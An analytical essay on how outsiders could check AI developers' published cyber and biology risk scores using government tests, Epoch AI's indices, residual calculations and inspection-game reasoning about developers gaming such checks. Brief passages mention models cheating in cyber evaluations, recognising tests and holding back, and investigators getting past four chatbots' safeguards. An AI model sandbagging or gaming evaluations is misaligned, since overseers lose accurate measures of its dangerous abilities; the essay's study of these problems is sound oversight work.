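AISI says it had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, but far fewer have a public result under their own name. Among the 2026 posts on AISI's blog whose titles name a language model, those on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 report cyber ability. The posts on GPT-6 Astra and an incident with Mythos 5 concern unsanctioned behaviour rather than ability, so they don't fit the regression. None of the posts is about Claude Opus 5, although AISI tested it. Outsiders know of that result through Mowshowitz's review.

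None of those posts concerns biological or chemical weapons. AISI publishes its chemistry and biology results as trends, plotted against the scores of experts with doctorates or similar experience. The experts scored 48% on the chemistry questions and 38% on the biology questions, and leading models now score far higher than the experts on the biology questions. These trends help readers judge the field as a whole, but an outsider checking a company's biology score would need the score of a named model. A government has security reasons to withhold that score, since even a bare percentage might tell an attacker which model to use.

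### CAISI's public evaluations

CAISI publishes more tables than AISI, and its reports often contain both general and cyber scores from the same tester. For example, its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, includes results on eight benchmarks for seven models from four developers. Four of the benchmarks appear below. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known software vulnerabilities, and Cybench consists of hacking challenges.

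| Model | GPQA | SWE-bench Verified | CVE-Bench (cyber) | Cybench (cyber) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 63.0 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | 71.2 | 42.6 | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 83.8 | 56.2 | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79.3 | 54.8 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 81.3 | 44.6 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.6 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

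These models date from 2025, but the results give an outsider what they need, which is both kinds of score for several companies' models. Seven models are still too few. A straight line predicting Cybench from GPQA leaves a scatter of about 15.5 points, so only a model more than 31 points below the line would stand out. The choice of danger test also matters, since Opus 4 beats OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss by 24 points on CVE-Bench but loses to it by nearly 3 on Cybench.

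CAISI fitted the capability ratings in its DeepSeek V4 Pro report to data from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, but the report's table gives ratings for only four of the models. If CAISI released the full table, outsiders would have an official predictor that covers several developers and includes tests nobody can train on.

The public record is heavily tilted towards Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

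| Developer | Public evaluation of its own models | Testing agreement with CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (2025), V4 Pro (May 2026) | none known |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025), Kimi K3 (July 2026, cyber only) | none known |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | none known |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (November 2024, with the UK) | since August 2024 |
| OpenAI | o1 (December 2024, with the UK) | since August 2024 |
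| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | none known | since May 2026 |

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, carried out the two tests from 2024. Since then, every model to receive its own public report appears to have been Chinese, with American models included only for comparison. Part of the reason is that CAISI can test a model it can download without anyone's permission. This focus makes the reports less useful for the check, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish danger scores that an outsider might want to question, while Z.ai published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2.

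### CAISI's private tests

CAISI tests American models under agreements with their developers. MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its public reports up to that date cover about seven models.

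The terms give CAISI much better access than any leaderboard has. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards, experts from other agencies may take part, and testing can take place in classified facilities. NIST says the purposes are to inform the government, encourage voluntary product improvements and understand international competition. The announcement contains no commitment to publish scores.

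In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials. Critics quoted by AP fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget.

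The rules for government testing are no more open. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalised a voluntary framework in August without releasing it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents on the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework provides for publishing scores.

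Two newer projects might produce independent test results. One is a NIST programme, reported in July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If it covers general skills and publishes results by model, it could supply predictors for checks on AI risk scores.

DualChem is a set of 600 unpublished chemistry questions that could serve peaceful or harmful purposes. Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI, built it with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the roughly 30 models Scale tested typically got half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. These results are the closest so far to an official chemical risk score for many models. But Scale ran the test itself, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought a large stake in Scale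 in 2025.

### National interest

A government may want its own country's models to look strong, or a rival's to look weak. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how this could affect the numbers even without any error in the tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones", against 28.5 for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". The report doesn't name those models or give each one's score, so nobody can add them to a regression. It also says the most capable models finished the range in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, again without naming them.

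The institutes tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled but left Kimi K3's in place. This difference probably had little effect, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A more important limitation was that Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the way it hosted the model restricted which tests the institutes could run. The institutes based their overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, and gave that rating a wider margin of error.

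Unlike the institutes' private tests, ExploitBench is public and developers use it too, so official and company scores can be compared directly if both count the same thing. Kimi K3 scored 32% in the joint test but never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in 41 tasks, so the score must include credit for partial progress. A company that reported only complete exploits would give the same model 0%, and an outsider comparing the two figures would wrongly conclude that the company had understated the score by 32 points.

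Results from a second government partly protect against national bias. AISI puts DeepSeek V4 Pro about five months behind the frontier on its narrow cyber tasks, while CAISI puts it eight months behind across five fields. These figures cover different skills, so the difference doesn't prove that CAISI was unfair. When both institutes compared GLM-5.2's cyber ability with that of other models, they placed it about level with Claude Opus 4.6, at least on AISI's narrow tasks.

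### The EU's legal powers

Unlike its UK and US counterparts, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has a legal right to evaluate general-purpose models. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it do so when the documents it has requested from a developer are not enough to judge whether the company is complying with the Act. The Office may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate Europe-wide risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

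Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these demands. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can't avoid such a test by declining to sign an agreement, and the AI Office doesn't have to accept the checkpoint the developer prefers.

The Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish its evaluation results, and Article 78 obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Office's evaluation powers also suit investigations better than routine measurement. If it tests mainly models that have already caused concern, it will have a small and unusual sample, which is a poor basis for estimating what a normal model scores. The Office could still use a test to follow up a flag from the check, or run the check itself using the confidential reports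 that companies send it.

### Testing without the developer's help

In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT as ordinary users, without telling the companies. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained largely workable plans for either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid.

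This avoids doubt about whether a developer supplied a special version. But the GAO ran only one test per platform, with two platforms in each scenario, and its detailed findings don't name the platforms. It agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The tests are evidence that safeguards can fail, but they don't provide a risk score for any model.

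Even with better access, official testers can be misled by how a model behaves during tests. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a tester counts a run in which the model cheated, the risk score may be too high, and if a model holds back because it recognises the test, the score will be too low. If a model held back in both the government's tests and the developer's, both would give the same low score. Comparing the two scores would not reveal the problem, though a regression on general scores might.

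### Audit laws

Laws that require outside audits might not add any scores to the public record, because an auditor usually examines whether a company has followed a set of rules and then gives an opinion. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires such audits for large online platforms, and the auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A similar audit of an AI company could confirm that it followed its own testing policy even if the policy called for weak tests.

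California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, and to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require those evaluators to publish their own scores. An audit law would add new scores to the check only if it required the auditor to run or repeat tests and to publish the score with the model version, harness and token budget.

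An auditor's opinion could still be useful if the auditor had access to the company's records. The auditor could confirm that the published danger score matches the test logs, that the company didn't leave out a worse run, and that the general and danger scores come from the same version of the model. Outsiders can't check any of this from a system card. These checks wouldn't show whether the company had tested hard enough. The auditor could find that out only by trying to get a higher score.

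## A worked check on published cyber scores

Developers and institutes have published more danger scores for cyber than for any other field, and Epoch AI has combined many of them into a cyber index on the same scale as its general one. The difference between a model's two index values is a ready-made residual. How much an outsider can rely on it depends on who ran the underlying tests. Developers often ran them themselves, even where the scores appear in an academic benchmark.

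### How the cyber index works

The general index contains almost no cyber tests, so Epoch AI calculates the cyber index separately. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI first fits 34 cyber benchmarks together with the general ones, which gives each cyber test a difficulty and a slope. It then holds those values fixed and re-estimates each model's capability, C, from its cyber scores alone. Apart from a small technical correction, it chooses the C that minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores.

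In Epoch AI's example of how to read such an index, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, but less well on other tests. Similarly, a model with a cyber index of 148 and a general index of 155 has a residual of −7 index points.

The cyber index can't show whether cyber skill has grown faster than general skill. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at the same values on every index, so all the indices rise at the same overall pace. The cyber index can still show a sudden jump by one model or a change in how one company's models compare with the rest.

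This scaling also gives the two fixed models a residual of about zero, whatever their developers reported. If OpenAI had understated GPT-5's cyber scores, GPT-5 would still be at 150, and stronger models would get cyber values that were somewhat too high. An understatement common to all companies would also be missing from the residuals, as it is in the ordinary regression.

### Who ran the cyber tests

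Epoch AI lists the sources of its cyber scores in an appendix to its June 2026 article on Mythos.

| Who measured | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking challenges at four levels of difficulty; two cyber ranges |
| OpenAI, on its own models | CVE-Bench; a set of hacking challenges, in an older and a newer set-up; 15 in-house cyber ranges |
| Anthropic | SCONE-bench (theft from smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain) |
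| Several developers, each on its own models | CyScenarioBench |
| Taken from the benchmark's own leaderboard or paper | Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym |
| Other companies and researchers | Microsoft's CTI-REALM; a web-attack test by the security company XBOW; InterCode-CTF and NL2Bash, both run by Lyptus Research |

The table has 15 families of tests. Counting each difficulty level, set-up and range separately gives 34, which is probably how Epoch AI arrives at that number. Of these 34 benchmarks, 18 come from OpenAI's system cards. Those 18 apparently cover only OpenAI's models, so they provide no evidence about Claude or Gemini models. They are also a weak check on OpenAI. If OpenAI understated all its models' scores equally on a test that no other company's models had taken, the fit would rate the test as harder rather than the models as weaker. An understatement would be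 visible only if it lowered one model's score relative to those of OpenAI's other models.

CyScenarioBench is more useful because several companies report scores on it. Irregular built the test and confirmed to Epoch AI that the companies' scores are comparable. Anthropic reported 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Google reported 0% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta reported 0% for Muse Spark. A zero sets only an upper limit on a model's ability, so the test doesn't distinguish Gemini 3 Pro from Muse Spark.

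The academic benchmarks are less independent than they look. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of them in the main set-up. Of the eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 did so, on one vulnerability and only with OpenAI's own command-line tool. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used 898 vulnerabilities from V8, the Linux kernel and other software. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and GPT-5.4 exploited 54. No other model exploited more than 15.

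*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post on an Anthropic website, discloses that Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview tests for both benchmarks. ExploitBench is scored automatically, and Anthropic gave its results and transcripts to the academic team, which verified them. This is a strong safeguard against false scores, although the public can read the transcripts only for publicly available models.

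The safeguards on ExploitGym were weaker. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, but Cheng and colleagues state that all models had identical prompts. AI judges also decided whether each exploit used the intended vulnerability. Claude alone judged Anthropic's runs, while Claude and GPT-5.5 both judged the other runs, and people settled their disagreements. In an audit, the Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that used an unrelated vulnerability. At that rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, far too few to explain its lead over GPT-5.5.

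The SCONE-bench scores may have a larger problem. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as 405 smart contracts and enters 100% for Mythos Preview, based on a remark that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. Cheng and colleagues make that remark about an updated version with only 12 contracts. If this is Epoch AI's source, Mythos Preview was scored on a different and much smaller set of contracts than the other models. A perfect result on 12 contracts is also compatible with a true success rate of about 74%.

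Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's jump to four sources: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-bench and AISI's cyber ranges. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on the first three, so only the AISI result is fully independent. An outsider with an ordinary account couldn't simply repeat those three tests on today's commercial models. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default safety filters back on, they blocked all of GPT-5.5's exploit attempts, so a tester without special access would have measured 0 instead of 120.

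### Estimating cyber ability twice

An outsider can test whether a developer's cyber scores agree with independent ones by estimating the model's cyber capability separately from each set of scores. Much of the material is available, since Epoch AI publishes the processed cyber scores and its *Overview* links to the code for the general index. The calculation has four steps.

1. Sort the model's cyber scores by who ran the model, which isn't always who built the test.
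2. Take each test's difficulty, D, and slope, a, from the joint fit.
3. Convert each score, p, into a capability: C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a. This is Epoch AI's formula solved for C.
4. Average the capabilities within each group, giving precise ones more weight, and compare the two averages.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, explains that a single score is enough to estimate a model's index, C. The precision of the estimate depends on the test's slope, difficulty and noise. With Epoch AI's noise formula, the standard error of C is about 2s / (a√(p(1 − p))), where s is the test's noise level, a is its slope and p is the model's score. The estimate is most precise when the slope is steep and the score is near 50%.

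The numbers in this example are invented. The model has an independently measured general index of 150, and s is 0.1 for every test.

| Test | Who ran it | Difficulty | Slope | Score | Implied capability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Independent tester | 145 | 0.10 | 60% | 149.1 | 4.1 |
| B | Independent tester | 152 | 0.15 | 44% | 150.4 | 2.7 |
| C | Developer | 148 | 0.12 | 35% | 142.8 | 3.5 |
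| D | Developer | 140 | 0.10 | 58% | 143.2 | 4.1 |

For test A, ln(0.60/0.40) is 0.405. Dividing this by 0.10 puts the model's capability about 4.1 points above the test's difficulty. The developer's 58% on test D is almost as high as the 60% on test A, but it implies a much lower capability because test D is easier.

The weighted average is 150.0 for the independent tests and 143.0 for the developer's. The 7-point difference has a standard error of 3.5, which puts it right at the usual threshold of two standard errors. A single index from all four tests would be about 147, which is 3 points below the general index. With a standard error of 1.7, that gap is too small to raise a flag. Combining the scores therefore hides a disagreement between the two sets of tests that is at least worth asking about. With four similar tests on each side, the same 7-point difference would have a standard error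 of 2.5 and be much stronger evidence.

A difference like this could also arise because the two groups of tests measure different skills or the testers used different harnesses. The next step would be for an independent tester to run test C or D.

Among real models, GPT-5.5 is the best candidate for this calculation because AISI and OpenAI have both tested it extensively. For the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners, there is little independent evidence beyond AISI's ranges and perhaps XBOW's test, and Epoch AI could not confirm any details of that test.

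### How unusual Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the cyber index since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the series containing this article as more opinionated, but the article gives wide intervals and documents its sources in detail.

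Epoch AI calculates that the general index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024. If the same rate holds for the cyber index, 7 months corresponds to about 8 points, with an interval from 3.5 to 15, and GPT-5.5's 3 months corresponds to 3.5 points.

These leads include any lead in general ability, which has to be subtracted to get a residual. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, estimated Mythos Preview's general index by running published scores through Epoch AI's code. It got 160.4 or 161.5, depending on the benchmarks used, which is one or two months ahead of the trend. Subtracting this from the seven-month lead leaves five or six months, or a residual of about +6 to +7 index points.

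On the same post's interpretation, Anthropic's own version of the index puts Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of the trend for Claude models. With that as the predictor, the cyber residual is only about 0 to +2 points, so Mythos Preview is roughly as good at hacking as its general ability would suggest. The two trends are not strictly comparable, since Anthropic's covers only its own models, and the cyber estimate is uncertain enough to allow either result. Still, whether the model looks like a cyber specialist depends on the choice of predictor.

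Neither predictor was independently measured. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) notes that Anthropic ran Mythos Preview's general benchmarks on its own harness and that the competitors' figures came from their developers without independent verification.

If the larger residual is right, a real difference in skill can be as big as the understatement the check is meant to catch. Anthropic could then have understated Mythos Preview's cyber ability by 7 index points, and the residual would have been close to zero. On a test of medium difficulty, 7 index points equal 14 percentage points if the slope is 0.08 and 35 if it is 0.21, compared with an understatement of 15 percentage points in the earlier numerical example.

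An honestly reported score could have a residual just as far below zero, and Claude Opus 5's may be an example. A threshold wide enough to let such reports pass would also miss many understatements of 15 percentage points.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, argues that the cyber abilities of models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5 follow a longstanding trend rather than a jump. Epoch AI claims a jump only in writing exploits. It is less sure about finding vulnerabilities, because Anthropic gave partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them and earlier models might have found as many with the same budget.

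### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Much of the disagreement about Mythos Preview came from treating two versions as one. *How good is Mythos?* found it only 0.75 months ahead of the cyber trend, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 1.36 months. A month later, Epoch AI estimated the lead at 7 months.

Epoch AI calls the two versions "Early", an internal checkpoint, and "April", the model that Anthropic gave to partners on 7 April. The names are easy to confuse because AISI's April test used the Early version. AISI calls Epoch AI's April version the newer checkpoint. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the Early version.

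The Early version was about as good as GPT-5.5. According to gentic.news, it scored 68.6% on AISI's expert-level hacking challenges and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The blog post relied on AISI's first results, so it was largely right about the model AISI had tested at the time.

The version doesn't explain the whole difference between 0.75 and 7 months. ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out after most of the scores used in the blog post, and the older tests left little room to show an improvement. On CyberGym, which the post considered its strongest evidence against a large jump, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI thinks models have essentially reached CyberGym's ceiling, partly because some of its task descriptions are too vague. CyberGym scores are also hard to verify, since all seven that the aggregator LLM Stats lists are self-reported.

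Mixing the versions would be a serious error in this check. The two estimates differ by about 6 months, or 7 index points. An outsider who combined the April version's general scores with the Early version's cyber scores could get a residual several points too low and wrongly suspect Anthropic of an understatement.

### Missing and overlapping predictors

Some models have a cyber index but no general one, so they have no expected score. Epoch AI gives the Early version of Mythos Preview as an example. It is an internal checkpoint, so outsiders can't run general benchmarks on it. The newer Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted users, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so most independent testers can't measure its general ability either.

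A general index, if one exists, may include some of the same cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists both ExploitBench and Cybench. An outsider should remove them from the index before calculating a residual, since the overlap would make an understatement look smaller.

ExploitBench matters more than Cybench for strong models. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card, reports that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved every Cybench task they attempted in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks. A score at the ceiling has little influence on the index, whereas ExploitBench still separates the best models. Removing both benchmarks leaves a small overlap, because Terminal-Bench 2.0 also contains some cybersecurity tasks.

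### Why biology is different

The same calculation isn't possible for biological weapons because there are too few comparable scores. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cyber, but none for biology. Its general index includes GPQA Diamond, which has biology questions, but no test of whether a model could help make a weapon.

A biology index would need several tests of dangerous capabilities that had all been run on models from different companies. AISI doesn't publish biology scores by model, and developers often use private tests. For Mythos Preview, the research organisation SecureBio helped Anthropic develop automated biology tests, and the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics was a partner in another evaluation, according to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card Wiki*. Outside experts can improve such tests, but Anthropic still ran its models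 on them and published the results itself. If a test has been run only on Anthropic's models, an outsider can't tell whether a low score means a weak model or a hard test.

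## How a developer could game a check it knows about

A developer that knows the check's formula can run the calculation before publishing and adjust its report until no flag appears. The adjustment may reduce its sales or be discovered later, so a developer will make it only if the benefit outweighs those risks.

### Reports just inside the limit

Game theorists analyse such situations as inspection games. One player decides whether to break a rule, and the other decides whether to pay for an inspection. Here an inspection would be an independent repeat of the danger test. Suppose that a developer gains G from an understatement that nobody discovers and loses L from one that an inspection exposes. If outsiders inspect a share q of all reports, understating pays as long as

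(1 − q)G > qL

so honesty pays once q exceeds G/(G + L). With a loss four times the gain, outsiders would have to inspect one report in five. If an inspection exposes only half of the understatements it covers, they would have to inspect two in five.

Outsiders may not keep this up, because inspections cost money and look wasteful while everyone is honest. If an inspection costs C and an undiscovered understatement does harm H, inspecting is worthwhile only when the chance of cheating is above C/H. Without a binding commitment, the two sides settle where developers cheat with probability C/H, which is 5% if the harm is 20 times the cost. A heavier penalty lets outsiders inspect less often but doesn't change the 5%. An outsider does better by announcing an inspection rate slightly above G/(G + L) and keeping to it.

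A published flag level makes inspections predictable, because outsiders question only the reports beyond it. Computer scientists call the study of how people respond to such rules strategic classification. For example, if a bank publishes its credit formula, applicants who fall just short will change whatever the formula measures by just enough to pass.

In the earlier numerical example, the expected risk score was 60 and the outsider flagged residuals below −12. A developer that knows this can report 48 whatever the true score is. This hides 12 points if the true score is 60, and 18 if the model is 6 points more dangerous than usual for its ability, so the developer can hide the most for the most dangerous models. The earlier 69% chance of catching a 15-point understatement applied to a developer that ignored the formula. A developer that uses its own general scores as the predictor and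 aims for 48 is never flagged.

The outsider can tighten the limit, but then has to question more honest reports.

| Flag below | Largest understatement that passes, for a typical model | Share of honest reports flagged |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 12 points | 2% |
| −9 | 9 points | 7% |
| −6 | 6 points | 16% |

When developers aim for the limit, their residuals also cluster next to it. Among 50 honest reports, about two would have residuals between −9 and −12, and the chance of seven or more is below 1%. Finding seven or more would be good evidence that some developers were aiming for the limit, but it wouldn't show which ones. Few danger tests have as many as 50 published scores.

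### Published and secret rules

If the outsider keeps the formula secret, a developer has to guess how much it can hide. But a developer flagged under a secret formula can't point out mistakes, such as a general score from the wrong harness or model version. The public also can't tell whether the outsider chose the formula after seeing the report, perhaps to embarrass a foreign company. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because a developer with many models learns a little about the limit from each report that passes.

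A public formula can still be hard to game if the developer doesn't know its inputs when it reports. Suppose an independent tester measures the general score afterwards, with the 2-point error assumed earlier, so that the flag level is −14.4. A developer that accepts at most a 5% chance of a flag can now hide only about 8 points instead of 12. It could run the same benchmarks to predict the tester's score, but it can't predict the random part of the error.

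Developers can also influence the fitted line. If a company made five of the 20 models in the fit and understated each risk score by 15 points, the line would drop by nearly 4 points on average, and the company could understate its next model's score by more without being flagged. Carmakers have had a similar incentive when their own measurements set the baseline for later limits. The outsider can prevent a company from shifting the line in its own favor by leaving its earlier models out of the fit used to judge its new one, if enough other models remain.

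### Five moves

Apart from aiming at the limit, a developer has several ways to change what goes into the calculation.

| Move | Cost to the developer | Trace | Best countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only some tests | Readers may assume the worst | A test in earlier or rival system cards is missing | A fixed list of tests, with a penalty for gaps |
| Weak settings for danger tests, strong ones for publicity | Almost none, since weak settings are often cheaper to run | Different tools, token budgets or numbers of attempts | The same settings for both kinds of test |
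| Different versions for leaderboards and risk testers | Embarrassment if users notice | The model on sale behaves differently from the ranked one | Version identifiers and spot checks |
| Delaying or refusing access | Loss of outside endorsement | Independent scores are late or missing | A public log of requests and a provisional flag |
| Lobbying over which benchmarks count | Staff time, and the need to persuade others | Consultation responses and revised benchmark lists | Choosing benchmarks by a published statistical rule |

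Economists who study disclosure usually advise treating an unreported result as a bad one. In the numerical example, an outsider could enter 72 for a missing risk score, two standard deviations above the expected 60. Any developer with a true score below 72 would then gain by publishing it. This approach would be harsh on a company such as Z.ai, which published no cyber benchmarks for GLM-5.2 and may not have run any. It also doesn't address private tests that outsiders don't know about.

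Weak settings are harder to spot because every tester has to set some limit. In the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories promise to test with at least the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and with tools equivalent to those the model will have in real products. A company that advertises a model with an elaborate agent but tests it for danger with a bare one would struggle to meet that standard.

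The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compares eight developers' reports with this duty in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). One entry records flexible token limits in cyber tests and five attempts in biological and chemical tests. These are strong settings, but outsiders can credit a developer with them only if it reports them. As Stein-Perlman suggested, the danger-test team can also run a well-known general benchmark with its own set-up, and a score far below the advertised one would be a warning.

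Under the Code, signatories give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, but they may delay publication for up to 30 business days after learning of the findings, and longer in exceptional cases. The Code describes 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most evaluations, so an evaluator who starts on release day might publish ten weeks later. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 and its successor was on a leaderboard in September, so many customers would have switched to a newer model by the time such an evaluation appeared.

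Lobbying is the least documented of the five, probably because no regulator yet runs the check. It is also hard to distinguish from expert advice. When OpenAI criticised ARC Prize's harness, it argued for settings that tripled its score, but it also had a sound technical point about how its products work. A published rule for choosing benchmarks helps. For example, the outsider could use whichever benchmarks best predicted the danger scores of models left out of the fit. A company would then have to show that its preferred benchmark predicts those scores better.

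### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented case of gaming concerns Arena (then called Chatbot Arena and run by LMArena), a site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals.

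"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers were testing many unreleased variants of their models on LMArena at once. In a sample of comparisons from January to March 2025, it identified 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4. Another 16 on the vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. It found none from academic labs. LMArena published scores only for released models, so a developer could test many variants and release the one that voters liked best.

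Publishing only the highest of several variants' ratings raises the published score even if the variants are identical, because the highest rating is likely to be a lucky one. If the random errors have a standard deviation of s, the highest rating is too high by an average of about 0.6s with two identical copies, 1.5s with ten and 2s with 27. Singh and colleagues also simulated variants that differ in quality, but their paper reports the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

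They then tried it on the real site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena disputed much of the study in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|
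| An unstated policy let a few favoured developers test privately. | The policy has been public since March 2024, and any developer may submit variants if there is capacity. Cohere tested nine models before release in 2025. |
| Private testing can add about 100 points. | That figure depends on a spread the researchers chose. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks as new votes arrive. |
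| Identical copies got different ratings. | The margins of error overlap. |
| Fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data. | Open models account for 40.9%, counting those with downloadable weights. |
| Google's and OpenAI's models appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, and Reka's in 3.3% at most. | The site shows the best models more often to improve the experience of users. |
| Training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. | The win rate comes from a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, not from Arena's voters. |

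A developer can exploit random error by picking the best result, so the 17-point gap between identical copies matters even though, as LMArena correctly says, it is within the margin of error. If the margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score around 20 points too high. This excess shrinks with more votes, as LMArena says, and its estimate of 11 points is plausible for 3,000 votes.

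Real differences between variants matter more. LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model, and that argument is fair if the developer then releases the winning variant. Meta did not do this with Llama 4. The programmer Simon Willison says the Llama 4 model that topped the leaderboard was different from the one the public received, and he calls LMArena's response a "pseudo-apology".

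Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was critical of Meta in general, but he had been in a good position to know. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier blamed differences between cloud services when others failed to reproduce the results. Those differences could explain why one model's scores varied between services, but not why the leaderboard had a different model.

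Using several models in this way is hard to detect from the scores alone, because each score is accurate for some version, even though no single version achieves them all. Epoch AI, for instance, compared scores on GPQA Diamond and found no significant excess in Llama 4 Maverick's published score.

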